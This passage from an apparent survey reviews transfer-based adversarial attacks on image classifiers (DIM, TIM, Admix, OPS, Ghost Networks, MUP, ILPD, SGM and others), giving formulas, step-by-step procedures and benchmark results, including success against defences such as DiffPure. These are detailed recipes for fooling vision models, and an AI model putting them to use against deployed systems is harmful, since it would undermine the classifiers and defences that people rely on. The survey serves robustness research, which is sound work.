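Gradient-guided sampling (GGS), from November 2025, complicates the story further. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that PGN flattens the loss surface but also lowers its peak. Their attack keeps the 20 neighbours but chooses each one using the gradient g̃ from the one before:

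x̂ᵢ = xₜ + |p| · sign(g̃ᵢ₋₁)

Here p is a new random shift for each pixel. GGS keeps the shift's random size but uses the previous gradient to point it toward higher loss. It then averages the 20 gradients and applies momentum, so a step takes half as much computation as in PGN.

Attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 succeeded against eight other networks an average of 28.6% of the time with momentum, 63.7% with plain random sampling, 73.8% with PGN and 79.9% with GGS. Replacing the last gradient in GGS with the sum of all the earlier ones lowered its success rate to 58.8%, apparently because the first few noisy samples then set the direction for the rest. Targeted attacks succeeded far less often against the same eight networks, averaging 8.5% with GGS and 1.5% with PGN.

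Niu and colleagues attribute the result to a surface that is both flat and high. This explanation fits their plots and implies that flatness alone is not enough. Sampling direction doesn't provide a simple explanation either, since MEF steers its samples towards low loss, PGN takes its second gradient downhill, and GGS samples uphill, yet all three beat momentum by a wide margin. All three average gradients over many points around the image. None of these comparisons varies flatness while holding peak height and the number and spread of samples fixed, so flatness is better treated as a useful guide for designing attacks than as an established cause.

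### Refining another attack's gradient

*Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, August 2026) is a wrapper that processes an existing attack's gradient before the update. It is based on the observation that different architectures respond to different scales of detail. Fine detail carries 1.75 times as much energy as coarse structure in a ResNet-50's gradients, but 0.88 times as much in a vision transformer's. A perturbation made on the ResNet may therefore contain too much fine texture to fool a transformer.

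At each step, Season does the following:

1. Blur the gradient to get a coarse part, and subtract this from the original to get a fine part.
2. Reduce the fine part to 70% strength everywhere except at the 15% of pixels where the surrogate's loss on the clean image is least sensitive, which are mostly background.
3. Keep a separate momentum total and a separate perturbation for each part.
4. Remove from the fine perturbation whatever points along the coarse one, so that the two are at right angles.
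5. Add the two together and clip the result to the budget.

The fourth operation computes d − (d·c / c·c) · c, where c is the coarse perturbation and d is the fine perturbation. Finding the least sensitive pixels takes one extra gradient evaluation per image, and the rest is arithmetic that takes little compute and uses gradients the attacker already has. Season is therefore model-agnostic whenever the attack inside it is model-agnostic.

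Season raised average success by 6.6 points when added to eight attacks on a ResNet-50. The gain was 4.1 points for momentum, 1.4 for NI-FGSM and 8.4 for variance tuning. Most of the average came from two other attacks, one that blurs the gradient (15.5 points) and one that averages gradients over darkened copies of the image (16.0 points). The darkened-copies attack had a baseline of 58.6%, below the 63.7% for plain momentum, but in the 2026 benchmark it beats momentum by 47.9% to 38.3%. Some of its gain may therefore reflect an unusually weak baseline.

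Wang, Gao and Xu found much smaller effects in a broader test. Across five convolutional surrogates, two budgets and two base attacks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.6, with an average gain of about 1.1. Momentum gained about 1.8 points on average, and an attack that randomly resizes its input gained only about 0.5.

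## Transforming the input before each gradient

Variance tuning and PGN measure gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the current image. Another large group of model-agnostic attacks changes the copies in more structured ways, such as resizing, darkening or rearranging them. At each step, the attacker makes k transformed copies of the current image xₜ and averages their gradients:

ḡₜ = (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢ(xₜ)), y)

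Tᵢ is the transformation that produces copy i, usually with random settings. The average replaces ∇L(xₜ) in the momentum formula. The attacker transforms the image only to compute gradients, so the target receives the adversarial image untransformed. Each copy requires one gradient evaluation.

Attacking each transformed copy amounts to attacking a slightly different network, f∘Tᵢ, which has to differ from f by the right amount. If a transformation left the loss unchanged for every image, the gradient would not change either, and the copy would add nothing. If it distorts the image so badly that the surrogate can no longer classify it, the gradient has little to do with the original image.

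### Resizing and padding

The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) is the simplest case. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) start from a 299 × 299 image. At each step, with probability p (set to 0.5), they enlarge it to a random size below 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame filled with zeros. Otherwise they leave the image unchanged.

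DIM uses one copy per step, so k = 1 and it needs the same amount of computation as I-FGSM. It does not average gradients within a step, but momentum combines the gradients from differently resized copies over successive steps. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 15/255, DIM raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5% for I-FGSM and from 36.6% to 63.9% for MI-FGSM.

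Xie and colleagues took the idea from defences that randomly resize images to disrupt adversarial perturbations. A perturbation that still works after resizing should depend less on the details of one network. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. Raising p, the probability of transforming the image at each step, to 1 improves transfer further but weakens the attack on the surrogate, because the attacker then never computes a gradient at the untransformed image.

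### Shifting, and why it becomes a blur

The Translation-Invariant Method (TIM) uses shifted copies. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed it for defended targets, which seem to rely on different regions of the image from ordinary networks. Let Tᵢⱼ shift an image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other. They maximise a weighted sum of losses:

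Σ wᵢⱼ · L(Tᵢⱼ(x)).

By the chain rule, the gradient is

Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ₋ⱼ(∇L(Tᵢⱼ(x))).

In other words, the attacker shifts the image, computes the gradient there, and shifts that gradient back. Doing this for every shift of up to 10 pixels would take 21 × 21 = 441 gradient evaluations per step. Dong, Pang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a small shift barely changes the gradient, so that ∇L(Tᵢⱼ(x)) ≈ ∇L(x). The sum becomes

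Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ₋ⱼ(∇L(x)) = W ∗ ∇L(x).

This is a weighted average of shifted copies of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring that gradient with a kernel W made of the weights. TIM therefore needs only one gradient evaluation per step.

In an invented one-dimensional example, the gradient along a row of pixels is (4, −2, 4, −2, 4) and the kernel is (¼, ½, ¼). Blurring changes the second value to ¼·4 + ½·(−2) + ¼·4 = 1, and the third and fourth values also become 1. The three middle pixels therefore all move in the same direction instead of alternating, which makes the perturbation smoother.

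The blur relies on the questionable assumption that the gradient stays in place when the image moves. Dong, Pang and colleagues justify this by the translation invariance of convolutional networks. They checked that the average loss changes little when an image moves by up to 10 pixels, but this does not establish that the gradient stays in place. If the loss were exactly invariant, the gradient would move with the image. Shifting the gradient back would then always recover ∇L(x), and the average would have no blur.

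Li and colleagues found that shifting the input itself works better than blurring the gradient, and they used input shifts in TA-Bench. The blur probably helps for a different reason, by removing fine texture from the perturbation.

That would fit the mixed results. With FGSM as the base attack and Inception v3 as the surrogate, the blur raised success against the denoising defence HGD from 2.1% to 18.4%. In the 2026 benchmark, TIM averages 38.8%, compared with 38.3% for momentum alone, but its effect varies widely by target. Success rises from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure and falls from 28.1% to 19.0% against Swin, a vision transformer.

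Against defended targets, success rose with the size of the blur kernel until about 15 × 15 pixels and then levelled off. Dong, Pang and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel against ordinary networks. Kernels that gave less weight to larger shifts did better than a uniform one.

### Darkening and mixing

The Scale-Invariant Method (SIM), from Lin and colleagues, averages the gradient over five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16. They chose to darken the copies because the average loss of four networks stayed stable when they multiplied pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. The darkest copy, scaled by 1/16 (0.0625), falls outside that range.

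Admix adds a faint second image before darkening. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, compute the gradient at

γᵢ · (x + η · x′),

where x′ is a random image from another category, η = 0.2 is its strength, and γᵢ runs through SIM's five scales. They use three such images per step, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 copies. If a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 50 in the added image, the mixture has 110 there, and the five copies have 110, 55, 27.5, 13.75 and about 6.9. With η = 0, Admix reduces to SIM.

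In Admix, the second image has to stay faint so that the original remains dominant. Wang, He and colleagues first tried mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels without giving either image priority. On an Inception v3 surrogate, mixup cut success against the surrogate itself from 100% to 71.8% and raised transfer to Inception v4 only from 43.6% to 44.2%. Admix, which also keeps the original label, still fooled the surrogate 100% of the time.

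In the same setting, the success rate against Inception v4 was 64.3% for DIM, 69.4% for SIM and 82.6% for Admix. These attacks use 1, 5 and 15 gradient evaluations per step, respectively, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the transformation from the effect of averaging more gradients. In the 2026 benchmark, DIM scores slightly higher than SIM with a fifth of the computation.

The benchmark also includes DEM, which averages gradients over several copies of the input resized by different factors. It scores 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DIM. Seven of the fifteen transformation attacks listed after DEM, including Admix, score lower. A new transformation therefore needs to beat DEM, not just DIM, before its gains can be attributed to its design.

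### Local and composed transformations

Resizing, shifting and darkening apply the same change to the whole image. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), from *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023), splits the image into blocks and applies a separate random transformation to each one. The blocks stay in place, so the image keeps its overall layout while its local detail varies greatly. SIA averages the gradient over several copies transformed this way.

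Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) also works on blocks but moves them around and rotates them. It aims to make attention heatmaps, which show the regions a network relies on, more consistent across networks.

Learning to Transform (L2T) learns which combination of transformations from a candidate set to use at each step of the attack. OPS (Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization) samples transformation operators together with random perturbations of the adversarial image, combining the transformations in this section with the neighbourhood sampling used by attacks such as PGN.

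Wang, Ge and colleagues combined all of these attacks with momentum and used a ResNet-50 surrogate. They give the exact copy counts for the last four attacks only in their published code.

| Attack | Copies per step | Average success | Average without the surrogate | Success against ViT | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (no transformation) | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
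| TIM | 1, with a blurred gradient | 38.8% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| SIM | 5 | 47.9% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.7% |
| DIM | 1 | 49.6% | 45.6% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Admix | 15 | 56.6% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 20.7% |
| SIA | several | 71.1% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 27.8% |
| BSR | several | 74.0% | 71.9% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| L2T | several | 76.4% | 74.5% | 63.2% | 42.1% |
| OPS | several | 91.2% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

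Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that local transformations improve on global ones and that combining transformations helps. Both are fair generalizations, but neither property guarantees a high score. MaskBlock, which hides one block of the image at a time, scores only 41.8%. ATTA, which trains a network to imitate the most harmful transformations, scores 40.2%.

OPS stands out most against defences. No other transformation attack in the benchmark exceeds 46.5% against DiffPure. Its gain is limited against the adversarially trained network, which it fools 60.9% of the time, compared with 40.6% for momentum alone.

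### Copies as an implicit ensemble

If the copies act as an ensemble, their number is the ensemble's size, so a fair comparison should use the same number for each attack. Liu, Ye and colleagues compared several transformation attacks this way, including SIA and OPS, with 10 to 101 copies per step. They used momentum and the same budget, step size and number of steps, as did the 2026 benchmark.

With 10 copies and a ResNet-18 surrogate, OPS had an average success rate of 72.5% against eleven other networks, slightly below SIA's 74.7%. But OPS gained much more from extra copies. Against CaiT, a vision transformer, increasing the copies from 10 to 101 raised OPS's success rate from 55.0% to 82.6% and SIA's from 54.0% to 66.2%.

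With 21 copies, OPS attacks from four convolutional surrogates succeeded against ViT between 42.8% and 72.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% in the benchmark. The benchmark used a different surrogate, ResNet-50, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, much of OPS's lead in the benchmark may come from the number of samples it averages.

Liu, Ye and colleagues also proposed an attack, which they presented in November 2025 as Block Stretch and Shrink and renamed FRO (Frontend Response-Oriented) in a July 2026 revision. They argue that copies add little if the surrogate's early layers respond to them in nearly the same way, so they looked for changes that should affect the early layers of both convolutional networks and transformers. They chose changes to local scale and overall geometry.

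FRO makes each copy as follows:

1. Choose two random cutting points along the height and the width, which divide the image into three strips each way.
2. Stretch or shrink each strip at random, keeping the total size of the image the same.
3. Tilt the whole result in perspective by a random angle of up to 15 degrees.

Suppose the cuts divide a width of 224 pixels into strips of 70, 80 and 74, and the random scores for the strips are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. In proportion to their scores, the strips get a quarter, a half and a quarter of the width, so their new widths are 56, 112 and 56. The middle strip expands and the outer two shrink, but the strips stay in the same order.

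To test the explanation, Liu, Ye and colleagues measured how 21 transformed copies of an image changed the output of an early layer in a ResNet-18 and in a vision transformer. For each network, they computed how much these changes differed between every pair of copies. They then averaged the absolute difference between the two networks' results. A small gap means that pairs of copies differ by similar amounts in both networks. The table shows these gaps alongside the attacks' success rates with a ResNet-18 surrogate and 21 copies. The DeCoWA attack warps the image elastically.

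| Attack | Gap between the two networks | Success against ViT | Average over eleven targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | 0.055 | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| SIA | 0.116 | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| OPS | 0.126 | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| DeCoWA | 0.193 | 53.7% | 78.4% |

FRO has the smallest gap and the highest success, as the explanation predicts. The other three do not follow the pattern. DeCoWA has by far the largest gap, yet it transfers to ViT better than SIA does. Liu, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap is not enough, because the copies must also differ enough to supply new gradients. The equal-copy results are good evidence that FRO is a strong attack, but much weaker evidence for the proposed explanation of its strength.

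### When transformations conflict

Combining transformations usually strengthens an attack. Li and colleagues searched through combinations of input augmentations and optimisers on TA-Bench and found that adding more types of augmentation generally lowered the targets' accuracy. Their best combination, which included random removal of patches of the perturbation, left the targets at 42.42% accuracy. But adding SIM's scaling raised this to 43.12%, and adding Admix raised it to 44.11%, so both weakened the attack slightly.

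They suggest that the combined changes push the image too far from the surrogate's training data. The experiment's design could also have contributed. They used one transformed copy per step to limit computation, so SIM and Admix lost their usual averaging. They also kept each method's default strength, although a setting that works alone may be too strong in combination.

FRO illustrates the second problem. The perspective tilt worked well on its own with a maximum of 30 degrees. When Liu, Ye and colleagues combined it with stretching and shrinking, they reduced the maximum to 15 degrees to avoid excessive distortion.

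A transformation can also reduce transfer success with some surrogates. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) tested DIM with two surrogates, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, attacking four other architectures and transforming the image at every step. DIM raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained surrogate still had the higher success rate with DIM.

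A little adversarial training of the surrogate can reverse the effect. In a series of ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the perturbation budget used in training, DIM raised success against Swin by 13.0 points with no adversarial training, but lowered it by 5.5 points at a budget of 0.5/255 and by 12.5 points at 2/255. Against ViT, the harm was clear only from 2/255 upwards.

Jiang and Chen explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing changes the direction of the gradient, which is a drawback with any surrogate. Combining gradients from differently resized images also cancels some of their noise, but this helps only if the gradients are noisy. When they added noise of up to 1/255 to an image, the cosine similarity between the old and new gradients was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one, where 1 means an identical direction.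 The adversarially trained surrogate therefore had little gradient noise to cancel.

Their direct measurements of bias and variance support this account, and they found that resizing did about four times as much harm as shifting. Their mathematical model is less convincing because it treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, which their own measurements show is a poor approximation. They present the mechanism only as a possible cause.

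The harm extends to attacks that already transform the image. With the adversarially trained surrogate and Swin as the target, adding DIM lowered the success rate of Admix from 44.3% to 41.1%, SIA from 46.1% to 40.4% and BSR from 41.2% to 36.1%. With the ordinary surrogate, adding DIM raised these rates by only 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points, perhaps because these attacks already vary the image enough. The largest drop, from 41.8% to 26.2%, came with an attack that adds random variation to the image's frequencies. The gradient-noise explanation doesn't account for that drop, because a direct measurement under this attack moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

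The effect also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, it was a few points in each direction at DIM's usual setting of p = 0.5, and on CIFAR-100 it was close to zero. Jiang and Chen propose turning DIM off whenever the gradient similarity exceeds 0.92, but this had no measured advantage over checking whether the surrogate was adversarially trained. Many attack implementations enable DIM by default, and leaving it on when testing a defence with an adversarially trained surrogate tends to make the defence look more robust than it is.

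## Changing the forward pass of a trained network

An attacker with access to the surrogate's code can change its layers instead of transforming the input image. This alters the surrogate's predictions as well as its gradients, but if the predictions get worse, the gradients may too.

### Removing the ReLUs

An experiment by Guo and colleagues on a VGG-19 shows this trade-off. To test Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of transfer, they deleted the ReLUs from the last two blocks, which made the end of the network purely linear. They used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 colour levels. The table gives success rates against a wide ResNet and the original VGG-19.

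| Surrogate | FGSM, wide ResNet | I-FGSM, wide ResNet | FGSM, original VGG-19 | I-FGSM, original VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-19 | 39.52% | 64.32% | 66.68% | 99.96% |
| ReLUs removed | 28.70% | 76.70% | 45.00% | 90.86% |
| ReLUs removed, then fine-tuned to the best epoch | 55.38% | 91.36% | 82.28% | 99.66% |

Deleting the ReLUs lets through gradient that they would have blocked. But the other layers learned their weights with the ReLUs in place, so the network now predicts worse. Guo and colleagues argue that a surrogate with poor predictions has input gradients unlike those of the targets. FGSM performs worse without the ReLUs, perhaps because it relies on a single gradient. For I-FGSM, which took 100 steps here, the benefit of the extra gradient outweighs the harm from worse predictions.

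Fine-tuning recovers much of the lost accuracy, and both attacks then transfer far better than they did from the original network. Transfer peaked after about 80 epochs (passes through the training data) and then declined, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They report the best-epoch figures only for reference, since a real attacker could not choose the epoch by checking results on the target. The choice is not critical, though, because every version with at least one epoch of fine-tuning transferred better than the original.

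The gain doesn't seem to come only from the additional training. A network trained from scratch without those ReLUs reached similar success against the wide ResNet and two other targets. However, its images fooled the original VGG-19 no more easily than they fooled the other targets, whereas the fine-tuned copy still resembled the original. When only the linear part was fine-tuned, success eventually fell below that of the original surrogate.

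Guo and colleagues' LinBP avoids this trade-off by changing only the backward pass. Other methods still change the forward pass, but mildly enough to preserve the network's predictions.

### Ghost Networks

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, make small random changes to one trained network and attack a different version at each step. In networks without skip connections, they insert dropout throughout, replacing a layer's input z with

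m · z / (1 − Λ),

where each entry of the mask m is 0 with probability Λ and 1 otherwise. The division keeps the average input unchanged. In residual networks, they scale the skip connections instead:

zᵢ₊₁ = λᵢ · zᵢ + r(zᵢ), with λᵢ drawn uniformly between 1 − Λ and 1 + Λ.

They choose Λ so that the network's accuracy drops by about 10%. For Inception v3 this gives Λ = 0.006, so dropout removes about six values in a thousand at each insertion. For ResNet-50 it gives Λ = 0.22, so each skip connection carries between 78% and 122% of its usual signal.

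The table shows average success against networks other than the surrogate, using a ResNet-50 and a budget of 8/255.

| Network attacked | Gradient evaluations per step | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 1 | 16.3% | 29.4% |
| One ghost, kept for every step | 1 | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| A new ghost at each step | 1 | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| The same ten ghosts at every step | 10 | 28.8% | 44.5% |
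| Ten new ghosts at each step | 10 | 35.9% | 50.6% |

A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the original network, as expected from its lower accuracy. The gain comes entirely from using many ghost networks. The attack samples a new one at each step, so the ensemble requires no extra gradient evaluations.

Ghosts also compared well with separately trained networks. With momentum and three gradient evaluations per step, attacking three independently trained ResNet-50s gave an average success rate of 46.8%, while attacking thirty ghosts of one of them gave 52.5%. Attacking ghosts of all three raised the rate only to 54.3%. The three networks shared an architecture, so the test doesn't show that ghosts can replace an ensemble of different architectures.

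*Proving Common Mechanisms* offers another explanation for the gain. It argues that dropout and skip scaling both produce perturbations with smaller interactions, meaning the effect of changing one pixel depends less on the changes to the others.

### Masking unimportant weights

Ghost Networks choose what to drop at random. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, instead drop the weights that matter least for the current image. Their method, MUP, borrows from network pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting weights that contribute little. It estimates how much the loss would change if weight θᵢ were zero:

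Vᵢ = |θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ|.

One backward pass gives the scores for all the weights. MUP then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero and computes the image gradient on the reduced network. At the next step, it starts again from the full network. It masks 15% of the weights in Inception v3, 30% in Inception v4 and 25% in DenseNet-121.

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 would score 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 with a slope of 0.3 would score 0.03, so MUP would mask the larger weight first. Yang and colleagues also tried ranking weights by size alone, which would mask the smaller one first, but this did not improve transfer.

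As the masked share grows, the attack's success rises, levels off and then drops quickly. For a given surrogate, the best range for the share was nearly the same for every target, so an attacker can tune it using any public network as the target.

Yang and colleagues tested MUP and Ghost Networks with three back-end attacks. TAIG-R averages gradients over 20 scaled and noisy copies of the image. The averages below cover two ordinary networks and six defended ones.

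| Surrogate | Back-end attack | Alone | With Ghost Networks | With MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 23.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Inception v3 | SIM | 37.7% | 33.6% | 42.8% |
| Inception v3 | TAIG-R | 55.6% | 50.9% | 60.5% |
| Inception v4 | MI-FGSM | 23.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| Inception v4 | SIM | 45.6% | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Inception v4 | TAIG-R | 61.4% | 49.5% | 66.6% |

MUP needs one extra backward pass per step to compute its scores. This doubles the computation for MI-FGSM but adds only a fifth for SIM and a twentieth for TAIG-R, so the extra computation is unlikely to explain MUP's gains with the stronger attacks.

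Ghost Networks lowered the average success rate of both of the stronger attacks, but nearly all of the drop came from the defended targets. For example, with TAIG-R on Inception v4, adding Ghost Networks raised the success rate against Inception v3 from 89.3% to 93.8% but lowered it from 37.1% to 17.2% against the denoising defence HGD.

Further evidence suggests that ghosts can help a strong attack against ordinary targets. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduced RAP, added random skip scaling to a targeted attack that already combined momentum, TIM and DIM. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, targeted success rose from 74.9% to 85.9% against DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 80.7% against VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% against Inception v3. This test used skip scaling, whereas the Inception v3 and v4 ghosts use dropout, so the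 kind of change to the network may matter as well as the kind of target.

### Mixing and perturbing hidden features

An attacker can change the features that pass through a network instead of dropping parts of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, change features only in the later layers, which tolerate a lot of damage. When they randomly masked half the features in the last sixth of a ResNet-101's layers, the network still classified 60.0% of images correctly.

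Their attack, DHF, makes two changes to each of these layers. It first mixes the features of the adversarial image x′ with those of the original image x,

(1 − η) · F(x′) + η · F(x),

where η is a random number between zero and a chosen maximum. It then replaces a random share of the features with their mean. The mixing has no effect at the start, when the two images are identical, and a larger one as the attack moves their features apart. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think that it steadies the gradient by drawing the features back towards those of an image that the network classifies correctly.

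In tests averaged over three surrogates, DHF raised MI-FGSM's success rate against ViT from 23.0% to 35.2%, while Ghost Networks raised it to 28.0%. DIM's success rate against ViT was 30.6% alone, 47.5% with Ghost Networks and 52.9% with DHF.

ILPD (intermediate-level perturbation decay) also mixes the two images' features, but for a different purpose. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed it to fix a weakness in two-stage attacks such as ILA, whose final features inevitably stray from the direction the first stage supplied. ILPD has only one stage, which is meant to produce a feature change that is both large and well directed.

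Writing the mixture as

F(x) + γ · (F(x′) − F(x)), with γ between 0 and 1,

shows how this can work. The later layers receive only a fraction γ of the feature change, so the attack has to find a change that raises the loss even after shrinking. In an invented example with γ = ½, a feature change of (4, −2) reaches the later layers as (2, −1). If that is enough to fool the surrogate, the actual image goes twice as far in the same direction, which leaves a margin for a target with a slightly different boundary.

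FAUG, which the 2026 benchmark covers, adds random noise to the hidden features. Adding a fixed value to a layer's output does not change that layer's derivative, but it can push the inputs of later ReLUs above or below zero and so change which ReLUs pass the gradient.

### Aligning the attack with the data distribution

The Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) is based on an explanation of why some images transfer. *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* reports that some images fool several networks after a little random noise is added, and that adversarial examples made from these images transfer much better than others. It proposes that such images lie in regions where real data are rare and networks have therefore learned little. Moving an image towards such a region should then tend to fool any network trained on the same data.

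A simpler explanation for the observation is that images whose predicted class can change under noise probably lie close to the decision boundaries of all the networks, which would make them easy to attack however common they are. The proposal therefore depends on whether steering perturbations towards rare data also helps with other images.

IAA makes two changes to a trained network. It replaces each ReLU with a smooth version, softplus:

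softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)).

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. With β = 10, a unit with an input of −0.01 passes back about 48% of its gradient instead of none. A larger β brings softplus closer to ReLU. IAA also reduces the influence of the later layers by multiplying the residual branches by a factor λ, so that a block computes z + λ · r(z). Wang, Mo and colleagues also favour the skip connections, but only in the backward pass.

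To choose β and λ, IAA needs a measure of how well the attack direction matches the direction away from the data. Let a(x) be the surrogate's loss gradient scaled to length 1, and let p(x) be the density of real images with label y. The density falls fastest in the direction −∇log p(x), so the alignment can be written as

A = E[a(x) · (−∇log p(x))],

where E is the average over real images. A is large when the attack tends to move images towards places where data are rare.

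Nobody knows p(x), but score matching, a technique for working with the gradient of an unknown log density, avoids the need for it. Since p · ∇log p = ∇p, the average equals −∫ a(x) · ∇p(x) dx. Integration by parts turns this into

A = E[div a(x)],

provided that a is smooth and the density fades to zero at the edges. The divergence, div a, adds up how fast each component of a changes along its own pixel. The attacker can estimate it without computing every term by drawing a random vector v of +1s and −1s and measuring

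v · (a(x + hv) − a(x)) / h

for a small h. Averaging this over many images and random vectors estimates A from nothing but images and surrogate gradients. Softplus helps here too, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and the formula requires a smooth one.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the identity. If the data follow a standard normal distribution, −∇log p(x) = x. With a(x) = x, not scaled to length 1, the first formula gives the average of x², which is 1, and the second gives the derivative of x, which is also 1.

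IAA then searches for good values of β and λ by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. It does not change the network's weights.

### Scores on the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran these attacks on top of momentum, and the ResNet-50 results are below.

| Attack | Average success | Average without the surrogate | Success against VGG-16 | Success against ViT |
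|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Ghost Networks | 43.9% | 39.2% | 77.4% | 18.2% |
| MUP | 46.6% | 42.3% | 76.5% | 18.5% |
| IAA | 48.1% | 43.7% | 81.7% | 19.5% |
| FAUG | 49.2% | 45.4% | 69.5% | 26.1% |
| DHF | 49.4% | 45.2% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| ILPD | 63.3% | about 60% | 87.4% | 44.6% |

The average for Ghost Networks is probably too low. The benchmark lists its success rate against Swin as 9.9%, compared with 28.1% for plain momentum, although Ghost Networks beats momentum on every other target except the surrogate. If 9.9% is a misprint for 39.9%, the average would be 46.2%. The benchmark also lists Ghost Networks among attacks that use four surrogates, but it seems to have used ResNet-50 alone, since it reaches only 77.4% against VGG-16, one of the four.

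The five methods other than ILPD gain only 6 to 11 points over momentum, and all average slightly less than DIM (49.6%), which needs no access to the network's layers. Mild changes to the forward pass therefore seem to add about as much useful variety as one simple input transformation. This is plausible because the changes must be small enough to preserve the predictions, and a slightly altered ResNet-50 keeps most of the original's peculiarities. IAA is the clearest example, with the best result of the five against VGG-16 but little improvement against ViT.

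The number of samples probably also limits the scores. Ghost Networks, DHF and FAUG can all draw new random changes for every gradient, and Ghost Networks improved considerably when Li, Bai and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step.

ILPD's much higher score suggests that changing the forward pass can help in ways other than adding random variety. ILPD shrinks the feature change, which makes the surrogate harder to fool, so the final perturbation has to change the features more than it would need to on the unmodified surrogate. DHF uses the same kind of mixing and gains far less, but it mixes in random proportions and also replaces some features with their mean, and the benchmark doesn't test these differences separately.

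## Changing only the backward pass

Changes to the forward pass must be mild, because stronger ones spoil the surrogate's predictions. An attacker can avoid this limit by changing only the rule for computing the gradient.

### How the two passes can follow different rules

Backpropagation uses each layer's output and a rule for converting the gradient at that output into a gradient at the layer's input. The rule is normally the layer's true derivative, but the attacker can substitute a different one in any layer.

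An attacker can also get the same effect with ordinary backpropagation by adding a constant, as Fang and colleagues did for residual branches. To give a layer h(z) the derivative of another function k(z), the attacker replaces the layer with k(z) + C, where C = h(z) − k(z) and backpropagation treats C as a constant. For example, a ReLU with an input of −2 outputs 0 and has a derivative of 0. With k(z) = z, C is 0 − (−2) = 2, so the output is still −2 + 2 = 0, but the derivative is 1. *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to combine several such changes in one network.

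### Favouring the skip connections

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM), from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, adds a single number to the backward pass. In each residual block's factor of 1 + r′, SGM multiplies the branch derivative r′ by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂zₙ · (1 + γrₙ′) · … · (1 + γr₁′) · ∂z₀/∂x.

With γ = 1, this is the true gradient. For two blocks, the product expands to

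1 + γr₁′ + γr₂′ + γ²r₁′r₂′.

SGM therefore multiplies the contribution of a route through k residual branches by γᵏ, which reduces the longest routes most. If every branch derivative in the sixteen blocks of a ResNet-50 were 1, the average route, weighted by contribution, would pass through eight branches with the true gradient but fewer than three with γ = 0.2.

SGM can also reverse the direction in which a pixel moves. In an invented example, two successive blocks have branch derivatives of 0.8 and −1.5, and the rest of the chain contributes a factor of 1. The true factor is (1 + 0.8)(1 − 1.5) = −0.9, so I-FGSM lowers the pixel value. With γ = 0.6, the factor is (1 + 0.48)(1 − 0.9) = +0.148, so SGM raises it. A sign-based attack moves the pixel by the full step even though 0.148 is small. Any γ below two-thirds would reverse the direction here.

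Raising this pixel by a very small amount lowers the surrogate's loss. But the true gradient is reliable only for such small steps, and an attack uses the whole budget. Wu and colleagues found that at a budget of 8 levels, a single SGM step fooled the surrogate itself more often than a single FGSM step did. The advantage disappeared only at budgets below 2 levels. An altered gradient can therefore work better than the true one over a long step, even against the network that produced it.

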